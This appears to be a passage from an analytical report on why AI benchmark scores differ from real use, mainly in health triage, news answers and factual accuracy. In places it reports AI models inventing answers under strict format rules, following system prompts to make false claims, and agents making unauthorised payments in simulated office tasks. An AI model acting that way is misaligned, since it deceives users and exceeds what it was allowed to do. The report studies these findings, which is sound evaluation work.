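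Questions about managing a chronic condition made up 5.5% of the total, while chronic conditions are the main reason for 39% of visits to doctors' offices in the United States. Prevention made up 2.7% of questions and 23% of visits. The shares for acute symptoms were about the same, at 24.2% of questions and 24% of visits. The largest group of questions, 29.3%, asked for general health education, and another 20.8% were about wellness and lifestyle.

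Most of the questions were also simple in form, with 96.4% in English and 91.9% consisting of a single message. Most (72.7%) were low-risk. Only 5.2% included laboratory results, and 0.6% contained text copied from a medical record. Fewer than 0.7% mentioned suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

These totals conceal large differences between the benchmarks, which follow from where the questions came from. The table compares four of the six.

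| | HealthSearchQA | MedRedQA | HealthBench | Fitbit Sleep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Search-engine queries | Posts to a medical forum | Simulated conversations | Case studies with wearable data |
| Median length in words | 7 | 150 | 16 | 659 |
| Learning about a health topic | 83.4% | 3.0% | 7.7% | 0% |
| Checking symptoms | 12.0% | 52.3% | 37.5% | 0% |
| Managing a condition | 0.8% | 11.0% | 8.0% | 0% |
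| Includes laboratory results | 0% | 17.7% | 2.2% | 0% |
| High-risk | 0.3% | 9.8% | 9.3% | 0% |
| In English | 100% | 100% | 81.5% | 100% |

A model could do well on search queries and badly on forum posts, and its average score would then depend on how many of each the tester included. The study's own totals also depend on its mix of sources. The two Fitbit sets supply 3,271 questions, about 17% of the total, but their creators drew these from only 857 case studies by asking several questions about each. Without the Fitbit sets, the share for chronic conditions rises to 6.7%, so the main finding still holds.

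Doctors' visits are a doubtful standard of comparison, though, because people may ask an assistant about different things. Rajkomar and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, in which nearly one in five involved personal symptoms or managing a condition. In the six benchmarks, checking symptoms and managing a condition make up 29.7% of questions. The categories may not match exactly, but by this standard the benchmarks do not obviously have too few such questions.

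Only 4.6% of questions came from or concerned people over 65, and 6.4% concerned children. The true share of older people is probably higher, because the labels depend on clues in the text. For example, a 70-year-old who asks about heartburn without mentioning age is counted as an ordinary adult.

The study also did not test whether models do worse on the types of question that are scarce. Rajkomar and colleagues reply that medical journals expect trials to report who took part, whether or not the people left out would have fared worse, and that benchmarks should meet the same standard. This is a reasonable rule for reporting, but showing that a missing type of question makes a score misleading also requires the other two quantities in the formula, the type's share in use and the model's error rate on it.

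### Why the gap can run in either direction

A system can do better in real use than in a test. OpenAI's "Production Benchmarks", for instance, contain challenging examples from real conversations, which the company chose because its existing models were not yet giving ideal replies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that error rates on them are "not representative of average production traffic". It also describes a test of factual accuracy that uses conversations in which users had reported a factual error. The company expects error rates on these to be much higher than in production.

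OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports rates of disallowed content for GPT-5.6 Sol in both selected and ordinary conversations. The model produced disallowed replies to 5.2% of the difficult prompts about sexual content. Using roughly representative ChatGPT conversations, the card forecasts disallowed sexual content in 0.07% of turns.

Some or all of that difference may come from subject matter rather than difficulty. The 5.2% is a share of prompts about sexual content, while the 0.07% is a share of turns on every subject. If 1.3% of turns concerned sexual content and the model failed on 5.2% of those, the overall rate would also be 0.07%. The difficult prompts would then have given the right error rate for their subject, and the whole difference would come from the subject being uncommon. Either way, 5.2% greatly overestimates how often an ordinary reply breaks the rules.

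A test can also make a model look safer than it is. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, its recent models had nearly perfect scores on its standard set of requests for disallowed content. The company noted then that emotional dependency and mental distress were hard to measure, partly because such conversations are rare. In October it published new tests of both in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The August version of ChatGPT's default model followed the company's rules on only 27.3% of the mental health prompts and 50.7% of the emotional reliance prompts.

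The figures reveal serious weaknesses in the August model that its nearly perfect score did not. Because those prompts were deliberately difficult, the figures do not measure how often the model failed in ordinary use. An updated model scored 92.6% and 97.6%. Some of that rise may come from the selection of prompts, since OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly.

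The same problem affects tests of how models respond to harmful requests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares the prompts in two public benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures of similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. A model that passes such a test could still behave badly in use, so the tester needs grounds for assuming that results on one kind of prompt carry over to the other. The benchmark prompts may be close to what real attackers write, so their distance from ordinary queries is not in itself a fault.

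A single test can contain both kinds of bias. Questions about obscure facts raise the error rate, while leaving out ambiguous questions lowers it.

### What an average hides

Even with the right mix of cases, an average can hide a group of users for whom the assistant works badly. Suppose a model errs on 2% of health questions in English and 20% of those in other languages. Its average error rate would be 2.6% with the language mix of the six health benchmarks and 5.3% with HealthBench's. Both averages are correct for their mix, but a Swahili speaker who saw either one would not know to expect one wrong answer in five.

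Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, call this *distributional concealment* and list it among three recurring problems in 28 cases of AI systems in use. In one case, a healthcare system meant to find patients in need was instead designed to predict insurers' costs, and it enrolled too few Black patients. Mondal and Bhardwaj propose that evaluators report results separately for each combination of user, goal and setting.

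Testing every combination of user, goal and setting is difficult because there are so many. Ten groups of users, ten goals and ten settings make 1,000 combinations, and 100 questions for each would require 100,000 questions. Mondal and Bhardwaj also accept that someone deciding whether to adopt a system eventually has to rank the options, which means giving some results more weight than others. A tester therefore has to choose in advance which few groups to report separately. Languages and dangerous topics are strong candidates, because errors there can be frequent and harmful without changing the average much.

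Suicide is the clearest example in the health benchmarks. Only 73 of the 18,707 questions mentioned suicidal thoughts, so a model that answered all of them badly would lose 0.4 percentage points overall. Of these, 62 were forum posts, and only nine came from HealthBench and the Fitbit sets. Nine questions are too few to test a model on, because a model that fails a fifth of such questions would still have a 13% chance of passing all nine.

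### Oversampling and reweighting

Using the same mix of cases as real use would not solve this problem, because rare cases would be just as rare in the test. OpenAI forecast that 8.6 of every 100,000 GPT-5.6 Sol turns would violate its harassment policy. At that rate, a random sample of 10,000 turns would contain fewer than one violation on average, and about 42% of such samples would contain none. Testers who want to study rare failures have to *oversample*, or include more of the relevant conversations than a random sample would contain.

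Suppose that 0.2% of an assistant's conversations involve a person in crisis, and that a tester can grade 10,000 conversations. A random sample would contain about 20 crisis conversations. If the assistant handles 10% of them badly, the margin of error on that rate is about 13 percentage points either way, so the estimate is almost useless. If the tester instead grades 1,000 crisis conversations and 9,000 others, the margin shrinks to about 2 points.

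The sample now contains far too many crisis conversations, so its plain average is wrong. If the model errs in 2% of the other conversations, the tester will find 100 errors in crisis conversations and 180 elsewhere, or 2.8% overall. To correct this, the tester gives each conversation a weight:

weight = share of its type in use ÷ share of its type in the test

Crisis conversations get a weight of 0.2% ÷ 10% = 0.02, and the others get 99.8% ÷ 90% = 1.11. The weighted error rate is 2.02%, which matches the result of the expected error formula. The tester gets a good estimate of the crisis error rate and loses very little precision in the average error rate.

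To reweight results by question type, testers need to know what share of real questions belongs to each type. They can estimate these shares from samples of production conversations or from public collections such as WildChat. If testers publish the error rate for each type, a hospital and a school could each use the same results to calculate an expected error rate for their own mix of questions.

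Weights can correct for selection if the tester chose conversations by topic and sampled fairly within each topic. If the set contains only earlier models' failures, the tester would also need a sample of the conversations those models handled well, because the failures contain no information about how the new model handles them.

Weights also cannot make up for questions that are missing altogether. Sun and colleagues prove that if a model improves only on questions whose difficulty falls in a gap between two neighbouring questions in the benchmark, the tester may be unable to detect the improvement, however many times the model repeats the test. In eight of their 25 benchmarks, the largest gap covered at least a tenth of the difficulty scale. They found that language models could write new questions to fill such gaps, with people checking the results.

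Finally, a weighted error rate counts all errors equally. In the crisis example, a dangerous reply to a suicidal person adds as much to the 2.02% as a wrong release date for a film. A tester could multiply each error by an estimate of the harm it does, but the result would measure expected harm, and people would disagree about the estimates. It is simpler to report the 10% error rate for crisis conversations next to the average.

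## Prompts, tools and product settings

A test score describes only the configuration that was tested, even if the test contains exactly the questions that users ask. A configuration is one version of a model together with its *system prompt* (the hidden standing instructions), reasoning effort, tools, required answer format and safeguards. Companies often choose different settings for their products than testers choose for their tests.

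### What differs between a test and a product

A product's name may cover several models. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, OpenAI used a router to send each ChatGPT message to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model, and switched users to smaller versions once they reached their usage limit. One user could get replies from several models on the same day, but each benchmark score applied to only one of them.

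Reasoning effort is how much work a model does before it replies. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it runs safety tests at the lowest settings in use, to match the vast majority of usage, and capability tests at the highest. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that the launch page for GPT-6 Astra describes its scores as the maximum at any effort. A buyer who compares a safety score with a capability score may therefore be looking at two configurations. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI also published curves across effort levels, so readers can look up the setting they expect to use.

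Forlini tracked the hallucination rates on the Astra launch page for a day. The page first listed 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A few hours later it listed 2% and 9.4%, which lowered Astra's rate from about a third of Sol's to about a fifth. By the next evening the original figures were back. OpenAI told Forlini that most results vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run, but two points is about half of Astra's original rate. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, noted that the system card does not give the number of test items, so outsiders have little basis for judging which figure is closer to what ChatGPT users get.

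System prompts can have larger effects. OpenAI tested its models on simulated office tasks, with and without the default instructions on when to ask the user for approval. Adding the instructions cut the rate of unintended outcomes, such as unauthorised payments, from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. Sol's rate therefore fell from more than five times Astra's to less than three times.

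These outcomes are actions, not false statements, but OpenAI's deception tests also omit a standard prompt that all its products include to prevent such behaviour. The tests may therefore overstate how often those products mislead people. A business customer's system prompt can instead make deception more frequent. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 follows system prompts to make false claims more often than recent Claude models do, when it judges the claims to be low-harm.

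Safeguards can change which model answers a prompt. In Anthropic's own apps, classifiers screened prompts to Claude Fable 5 and sent flagged ones to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how the coding app recorded the switch only in a separate log, so an evaluator who did not search the logs would credit Fable 5 with the weaker model's work. An evaluator studying Fable 5 itself has to remove those answers, but someone deciding whether to use the app should keep them, for the same reason that an intention-to-treat analysis keeps patients who switched treatment.

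### Web search on and off

The clearest published comparison of a single setting, browsing, comes from the GPT-5 system card. It reports tests of biographies (FActScore) and of detailed accounts of concepts and of particular objects, such as people or places (two parts of the LongFact benchmark). OpenAI's o3 model listed the factual claims in each reply and checked them on the web. The table brings together OpenAI's published results with browsing off and on, and shows the share of claims that o3 judged false.

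| Model | Concepts, off → on | Objects, off → on | Biographies, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 thinking | 1.1% → 0.7% | 1.4% → 0.8% | 3.7% → 1.0% |
| GPT-5 thinking mini | 0.9% → 0.6% | 1.8% → 0.8% | 3.7% → 1.0% |
| GPT-5 thinking nano | 0.9% → 0.9% | 3.1% → 1.9% | 7.8% → 2.1% |
| o3 | 5.9% → 4.5% | 7.9% → 5.1% | 24.2% → 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 2.3% → 3.1% | 9.6% → 4.1% | 37.7% → 5.1% |
| GPT-5 main (fast model) | 0.8%, off only | 1.3%, off only | 6.9%, off only |
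| GPT-4o | 0.9%, off only | 1.1%, off only | 5.6%, off only |

Browsing mattered most for biographies, where it cut o4-mini's error rate by a factor of about seven. It made little difference on concepts, where o4-mini did slightly worse with it. Without browsing, o3 made far fewer errors in biographies than o4-mini, but with browsing it made slightly more. Both settings are common in practice, because ChatGPT browses by default and many developers who use OpenAI's models through the API do not turn browsing on. The error rates with browsing may be slightly too low, since a grader that also searches the web could accept a mistake that the model copied from a website.

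The effect is larger still for short factual questions. GPT-5 thinking answered 55% of SimpleQA questions correctly without web access. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) report in *HalluHard* that it answered 95.1% correctly with web access. They consider SimpleQA nearly exhausted in that setting because about 3% of its reference answers are probably wrong.

Fan and colleagues built a harder test to measure how often models still hallucinate when they can search the web. It has 950 opening questions on law, medicine, research and coding. A second language model plays the user and asks follow-up questions, and the model under test has to cite a source for its factual claims. Except on the coding questions, the grader finds each source, reads the text and counts a claim as a hallucination if the source does not exist or does not support it. Claude Opus 4.5 had a hallucination rate of about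 60% without web search and about 30% with it, the lowest rate of any configuration.

This test is stricter than OpenAI's because it counts a true claim with the wrong citation as a failure and deliberately covers little-known material. The 30% is therefore not a guide to ordinary use, but it does show that search helps a model find a real source more reliably than it helps the model report that source correctly. Across these results, the effect of search ranged from slightly harmful to a sevenfold reduction in errors, depending on the model and the question, so no fixed rule can convert a closed-book score into an expected score for an app with search.

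Newer system cards make such comparisons harder. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, reports that with browsing on, the reasoning version had a hallucination rate below 1% in each of five domains, including law, tax and current events. The hallucination section of the GPT-6 Astra card covers only the test built from user-reported errors and does not describe a comparison with browsing off. Readers also have to check the browsing setting when they compare cards. OpenAI gave o3 browsing in its card for ChatGPT agent, which can always browse, and o3's factual scores were better there than in o3's own card.

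### The form of the answer

Testers like short, fixed answers because they are easy to score, but requiring them can lead a model to make false statements. OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 questions about images after removing the images. The model invented an answer 88.8% of the time when the prompt imposed strict output rules, such as giving only an integer, and 54% of the time when the rules were more lenient. GPT-5.1's rates were nearly the same under strict and lenient rules (34.3% and 34.1%). According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 prioritized following the instruction over admitting that it could not answer. A test with only strict rules would therefore have exaggerated the difference between the two models, although GPT-5.2 did worse under both.

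The most thoroughly examined case is medical *triage*, deciding how urgently a patient needs care. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer feature for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it at Mount Sinai in New York (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They wrote 30 scenarios, each in one version with symptoms only and another with findings such as laboratory results. They varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether a friend or relative had made a misleading remark, which gave 960 replies. In each reply, ChatGPT Health had to choose a letter: A (stay at home), B (see a doctor within weeks), C (see a doctor within 24–48 hours) or D (go to the emergency department now). Three physicians had set the correct levels in advance.

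D was the only correct choice in 64 of the replies, and ChatGPT Health chose C in 33 of these (51.6%), a figure that made headlines. The 64 replies covered only two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The researchers found no under-triage in 128 replies on four textbook emergencies, including stroke and severe allergic reaction.

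In PRECIS-2 terms, the study's setting was pragmatic, since it used the live consumer website, but its delivery was very explanatory. The prompt told ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message, to pick a letter even if it would normally ask a question first, and to state its confidence. In the published *Peer Review File*, one reviewer thought real patients would not write like this and suggested letting the system reply freely. Ramaswamy and colleagues answered that they had standardised the prompts to isolate the factors they were studying, "at the cost of ecological validity". They also argued that the system was unlikely to do better with the incomplete descriptions real patients give.

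OpenAI disagreed. In *Benchmark bickering*, Kucharski quotes a member of its health team, who posted the result of a re-run on the same scenarios in which the model could reply naturally and ask follow-up questions. It asked for more information in over 80% of the apparently worrying cases. This is good evidence that the original instructions suppressed follow-up questions the product normally asks. The 80% figure doesn't measure accuracy, though, because a model can ask a sensible question and still give bad advice after getting the answer.

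### The Macquarie re-runs

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) at Macquarie University in Sydney investigated the format more systematically in two studies, reported in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. In one, the only study in an earlier version of the paper, five models answered 17 newly written scenarios. The models chose the right triage level in 70.1% of replies to natural messages and 63.6% of replies under exam-style instructions.

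On one asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in only 4 of 25 runs when it had to answer with a letter, but in all 25 when it could use its own words. Gemini 3.1 Pro never recommended it when limited to a letter, but did in all 25 runs when it could use its own words. Two Claude models correctly recommended it every time in both formats. The researchers concluded that natural interaction corrected the triage errors.

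They have since withdrawn that conclusion. The natural condition had changed both the system prompt and the answer format, and some of its messages left out measurements. For the second study, they had a language model rewrite Mount Sinai's 60 cases in a patient's voice without changing any facts. They then ran the original and rewritten cases through six models, with and without requiring a letter as the answer. The table shows the share of replies within the accepted range and, in brackets, how often the models under-triaged the four emergency cases.

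| | Reply with a letter | Reply in free text |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 81.8% (17%) | 80.6% (35%) |
| Patient's wording | 84.4% (21%) | 78.7% (50%) |

Free-text replies now looked worse than single-letter ones, and the most natural combination gave almost the same under-triage rate as the original headline. The replies were less alarming than that rate suggests. Every free-text reply that scored too low was graded C. A typical one told a patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis to check glucose and ketones at once, see a doctor that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or impossible to get. Graders told to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions often marked this as C. When the same message asked for a single letter, all 12 replies were D.

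Part of the difference arises when a grader reduces a conditional plan to one letter. Another part may be a real change in the models' advice, because they wrote a new reply for each format. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate these two causes.

The 51.6% depends on two conditions and one unusual prompt, so it does not estimate how often ChatGPT Health misjudges emergencies. The asthma result is more robust. ChatGPT Health chose C in 28 of 32 replies, and in every format the Macquarie models usually rated the symptoms-only version below an emergency. It is unclear whether these answers were wrong. Mount Sinai's three physicians considered the case an emergency, but the physician who audited the Macquarie replies, a co-author, did not think D was the only defensible answer for a patient who could still speak in full sentences.

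The other five errors concerned ketoacidosis, and all occurred when the message included laboratory results. The Macquarie models recommended the emergency department for that patient in every run and format. But the re-run included only one of the 16 variants, and ChatGPT Health had answered that variant correctly too, so the re-run neither reproduces nor explains these errors.

The dispute does not affect a separate finding about the banner that ChatGPT Health can show with the number of a crisis line. For a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 replies when the message described only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal laboratory results. The answer format was the same both times, so it cannot explain the difference. The Macquarie researchers could not have checked this because they used the API, and the banner is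 part of the product. Their test used more realistic messages than Mount Sinai's, but in a less realistic setting.

Neither group let the patient answer the model's questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues call for a test with scripted patient answers, so that a grader scores each model's advice only after its questions have been answered. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that newer models under-triaged some of 50 high-risk respiratory questions: 4 for ChatGPT-5.5, 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. The cases differ from Mount Sinai's, so these figures do not show whether models have improved, but they do show that under-triage is not confined to one product or one prompt.

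### The wording of the question

In the second Macquarie study, rewording the text without changing the facts had modest effects on accuracy. Putting the original text in a patient's words raised average accuracy by 2.6 points when the models had to answer with a letter, and lowered it by about 2 points when they replied freely. For individual models, the change in letter-answer accuracy ranged from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 6.7. These results come from triage decisions rather than factual questions.

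It is also hard to reword a question without changing its content. A physician compared the 60 rewrites with the originals and rejected 8, for example because a softer phrase made the case sound less urgent. Without this check, researchers could mistake the effect of lost information for sensitivity to style.

Added instructions can have a larger effect than a change of style. In a single run, Fraile Navarro and colleagues told the models to reason like a frontline clinician and to consider separately how serious a condition was and how soon someone had to see the patient. GPT-5.3 Instant then scored 90.0%, against 74.2% to 86.7% in the four other formats. Few patients would think to add such an instruction, but a company can put it in the system prompt for everyone.

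Users also add remarks that should not affect the answer. In the Mount Sinai study, on cases where two neighbouring levels were both acceptable, ChatGPT Health's recommendation shifted in 13.3% of replies when the prompt included a misleading remark from a friend or relative, compared with 3.3% when it did not. Nearly all of the shifted recommendations stayed within the acceptable range. The effect was much larger in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, which changed what the user seemed to want. Models lost most of their caution when a question became a request for advice. The two studies measured different things, but they suggest that testers should worry more about the purpose a prompt implies than about synonyms.

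The layout of the input also matters. *HalluWorld* (2026) tested models on questions about a simulated world, presenting its state in two formats. With a grid, o3-mini still counted objects with nearly 100% accuracy, while GPT models without reasoning dropped to between 13% and 25%. Questions about whether an object was present remained easy in both formats, so a test limited to those questions would not have revealed the effect of layout.

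### News answers from consumer assistants

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is the largest test of ordinary products on current affairs. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran the study with the BBC. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages, and their journalists graded more than 3,000 replies. DW, the German international broadcaster and a participant, lists the criteria as accuracy, sourcing, context, appropriate editorialising and the separation of fact from opinion.

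In the EBU–BBC study, 45% of replies had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, and 20% of replies had major problems with accuracy. The News' *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds* reports that the share of replies with any problem, including minor ones, was 81%. The 20% figure is the most relevant to how often an assistant says something false about the news. A reply that described an election correctly but included a misleading link would count towards the 45% but not necessarily the 20%.

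Gemini raised the 45% average considerably. It had significant problems in 76% of its replies, according to *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*. The EBU and BBC found significant sourcing problems in 72% of its replies, compared with under 25% for every other assistant. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the replies, the other three must have averaged about 35% for significant problems of any kind, so the overall 45% doesn't describe any of the four well.

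The choice of products was pragmatic, because the broadcasters tested assistants that the public uses. They tested them in many languages and graded full replies instead of matching short answers. The choice of questions was less pragmatic, because the broadcasters asked their own for the study instead of sampling users' questions. They also judged the replies by professional standards that many readers would not apply. Trained journalists are well qualified to spot false claims about the news, but as publishers the broadcasters have a direct interest in how assistants credit their work, which is a reason to read the sourcing figures separately from the accuracy figures.

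Their standards for refusals also differ from a typical benchmark's. A companion toolkit from the EBU and BBC lists as faults both refusing a legitimate news question and being inappropriately sensitive to a prompt's wording. An assistant that declined every difficult question would lower its hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience but do badly by the toolkit's standards.

The study followed a smaller one that the BBC published in February 2025. In October 2025, the EBU (2025) was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. The published error rates apply to the assistants as they were in 2025, and the companies have since replaced the underlying models.

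## What users do with the assistant and its answers

The triage studies scored replies that nobody had to act on. In ordinary use, a person may leave out details the assistant needs, miss the correct answer among several suggestions, or not believe it. A model that can almost always produce the correct answer may therefore still leave its users misinformed. Measuring how often this happens requires studies with human participants.

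### From 95% to 34%

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised study of chatbots as a source of medical advice, with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios in which someone at home has to decide whether to seek care, and agreed on the right choice for each, from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions relevant to each scenario. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, who used whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Participants in all groups chose a level of care and named the conditions they had considered.

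Given the full text of a scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time, but participants who consulted the same models named one less than 34.5% of the time. The control group did significantly better than these participants, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. If a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group did.

In *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, Raman and colleagues reanalysed the study to find where correct answers were lost, adding two steps between the first figure and the last.

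| Who describes the case | Form | Whose answer counts | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | One message | The model's | 95% |
| Patient | One message | The model's | 83% |
| Patient | Conversation | The model's | 64% |
| Patient | Conversation | The user's | 34% |

The "patients" here are the study's participants. Replacing the doctors' text with a participant's message lowers the score by 12 points. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16 of them the participant's first message lacked some of the necessary information.

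The score drops another 19 points when a conversation replaces the single message. This is surprising, because a conversation lets the model ask for missing details, and in seven of those 16 cases the participant did mention further symptoms later. In two of the 30 conversations, however, the model started with a correct suggestion and added incorrect ones as more details came in. Two participants sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

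The last 30 points are the difference between what the model suggested and what the participant concluded. Much of this gap may come from participants having to choose between suggestions, rather than from ignoring good advice. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, 34% of them relevant. Participants wrote down an average of 1.33 conditions, 38.7% of them relevant, so their choices were only slightly better than a random pick from the model's suggestions. Someone who hears two suggestions, one of them right, and writes down one at random will be right half the time, and half of 64% is 32%, close to the observed result. The scoring rule also favoured the models, which got full credit for a relevant condition anywhere in their lists. An assistant that made clear which suggestion was most likely might therefore recover many of these points without more medical knowledge.

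The 64% figure is uncertain. Bean and colleagues themselves counted a relevant condition in 65.7% of conversations with GPT-4o, 67.0% with Llama 3 and 73.2% with Command R+, an average of about 69%. With that average, 14 points would be lost in the conversation and 35 in the user's decision.

The gap between the models alone and participants using them was much smaller for choosing where to seek care (12 points) than for naming conditions (61 points). The models chose the right level of care in 56.3% of cases on their own, and participants using them did so in at most 44.2%, about the same as the control group. The 12-point gap is the better starting point for judging whether chatbots send people to the right place.

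Raman and colleagues call the 34% deployment performance, which overstates how closely the study resembled real use. Participants received £2.25 each to imagine symptoms they did not have, and they used a research platform instead of a consumer app. A person with real chest pain might describe it better, or might be too frightened to describe it well. The study was pragmatic in letting people write their own messages and disregard the replies, but its cases and recruitment were explanatory.

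### Dividing up the gap

Raman and colleagues write the evaluation–deployment gap as a sum with one term for each assumption that holds in the test but fails in use:

*R*<sub>D</sub>(*f*) − *R*<sub>B</sub>(*f*) = Σ<sub>a</sub> Γ<sub>a</sub>

Here *f* is the model, *R*<sub>B</sub> is its performance on the benchmark and *R*<sub>D</sub> its performance in deployment. Γ<sub>a</sub> is the contribution of assumption *a*. With the figures above, the sum is

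34 − 95 = (−12) + (−19) + (−30) = −61 points

The formula is an approximation for ranking assumptions by importance, because the size of each term depends on the order in which the tester drops the assumptions. Suppose the tester had switched to a conversation first and then replaced the doctors' messages with patients' messages. A doctor's complete description leaves the model little to ask about, so the conversation might have lowered the score by only 2 points, from 95% to 93%. Switching to patients' messages would then have lowered it by the other 29 points. A conversation lowers the score more when the first message is incomplete, and the formula attributes this extra loss to whichever change comes second. An assumption that makes a large contribution in several orders is a safer target for further work than one that does so in a single order.

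The first two changes add up to 31 points, since both orders lead from 95% to 64%. Raman and colleagues conclude that the gap splits about equally between the conversation and the user's decision. But this equal split also depends on the order, because it puts the user's decision last. Suppose users had instead made their decision after the model had read the doctor's full text. In the study, the users' score was 53% of the models' score in conversation (34 ÷ 64). If the same ratio held here, 95% would become about 50%. The user's decision would then account for 45 points, and the patients' messages and the conversation for only 16. Nobody has run that version of the test, but the user's decision matters a great deal in both calculations.

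The effect of each step can also be expressed as a ratio instead of in percentage points. The scores after the three steps were 87%, 77% and 53% of the scores before them, and multiplying 95% by all three gives 34%. These ratios do not depend on the order of the steps if each step loses the same share of correct answers wherever it comes in the sequence. This is also an assumption, and the doctor's complete description shows how it could fail.

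### Task and outcome assumptions

The first two steps involve what Raman and colleagues call *task assumptions*, which are assumptions that the conversations in the test resemble those in use. Examples are that patients write as completely as doctors and that they send only one message. Formally, the hypothesis is that prompts and replies have the same joint distribution in the benchmark as in deployment. A tester can check this from conversations alone, by comparing samples from the two settings.

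The last step involves an *outcome assumption*, that the score tracks the result that matters. Checking it requires data on people. One such assumption is that users adopt the model's answer as their own. Another is that a surrogate outcome, such as a doctor's opinion of a care plan, improves only when patients' care does. *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions* (2026), a plain-language summary, gives the example of a model that correctly diagnoses appendicitis, which a benchmark would record as a success even though the patient dismisses the advice.

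Testers can use this distinction to decide what to spend money on. Collecting patients' own messages and testing whole conversations could account for the first 31 points. The other 30 require a behavioural study or a randomised trial, which is why Raman and colleagues recommend documenting a benchmark's assumptions on a "BenchmarkCard" and testing them in stages.

The same limit applies to *silent deployment*, one of the levels of evidence that *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* places between benchmarks and randomised trials. A hospital runs the model on current patients but hides its output from the staff. The hospital can test task assumptions on real cases, but it can't test whether staff would misread the advice, because they never see it.

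Raman and colleagues accept that the two categories shade into each other, since checking some assumptions may take both conversations and data on people.

Testers would save a great deal of money if another language model could play the user. When Bean and colleagues tried this with their own scenarios, the simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more often than the human participants. The simulation also failed to show which scenarios people would find hard. The average scores of simulated and real users on each scenario were unrelated for naming conditions and weakly related for choosing the level of care. On the level of care, simulated users were either always right or always wrong in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, while real people varied much more. A better simulation may be possible, but its designers would need to check it against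 results from real users.

Exam questions were no better at predicting how well people did when using the models. Bean and colleagues picked 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The models' scores on these were largely uncorrelated with users' results. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions for a scenario while its users scored under 20%.

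All of these results come from a single study, with data from August to October 2024. Developers have since released several generations of better models. *MedMT-Bench* (2026) tests models on long medical conversations, and human graders gave GPT-4o 31.5% and GPT-5, at high reasoning effort, 59.75%. In the simulated consultations of *AIPatient Arena* (2026), the diagnosis score rose from 2.69 for GPT-4o to 3.55 for GPT-5.5, on a scale where the best scores for conversational skill were close to 5. The loss of correct answers in conversation is therefore probably smaller than the 19 points for newer models. Neither test had human users, so neither is evidence about the last 30 points.

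### Hospital records and Nigerian clinics

Raman and colleagues discuss two other medical studies, the older of which is a clear case of a failed task assumption. In *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024) used the records of 2,400 hospital patients with acute abdominal pain, each with one of four diagnoses. Privacy rules prohibited sending these records to commercial services such as ChatGPT, so the researchers tested models built on Llama 2, which are now only of historical interest.

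The models received the cases in two ways. In one, they were given the history, examination, laboratory results and scan reports together. In the other, they were given only the history and had to request the rest. Accuracy fell from 58.8% to 45.5% for Llama 2 Chat, from 67.8% to 54.9% for OASST and from 65.1% to 53.9% for WizardLM. The models often failed to request the information they needed. WizardLM requested a physical examination, which every relevant guideline recommends, for only 64% of patients. Medical exams do not test the ability to request the right information. The study was a simulation in which no doctor or patient used the models, so it does not test assumptions about outcomes.

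*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 660 patients at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, in early 2025. Community health workers with three years' training wrote a care plan for each patient, received comments on it from a language model and revised it. A physician at the clinic then examined and treated the same patient without seeing either plan, and afterwards judged both plans without being told which was the original. The researchers also offered laboratory tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary infection to patients with relevant symptoms.

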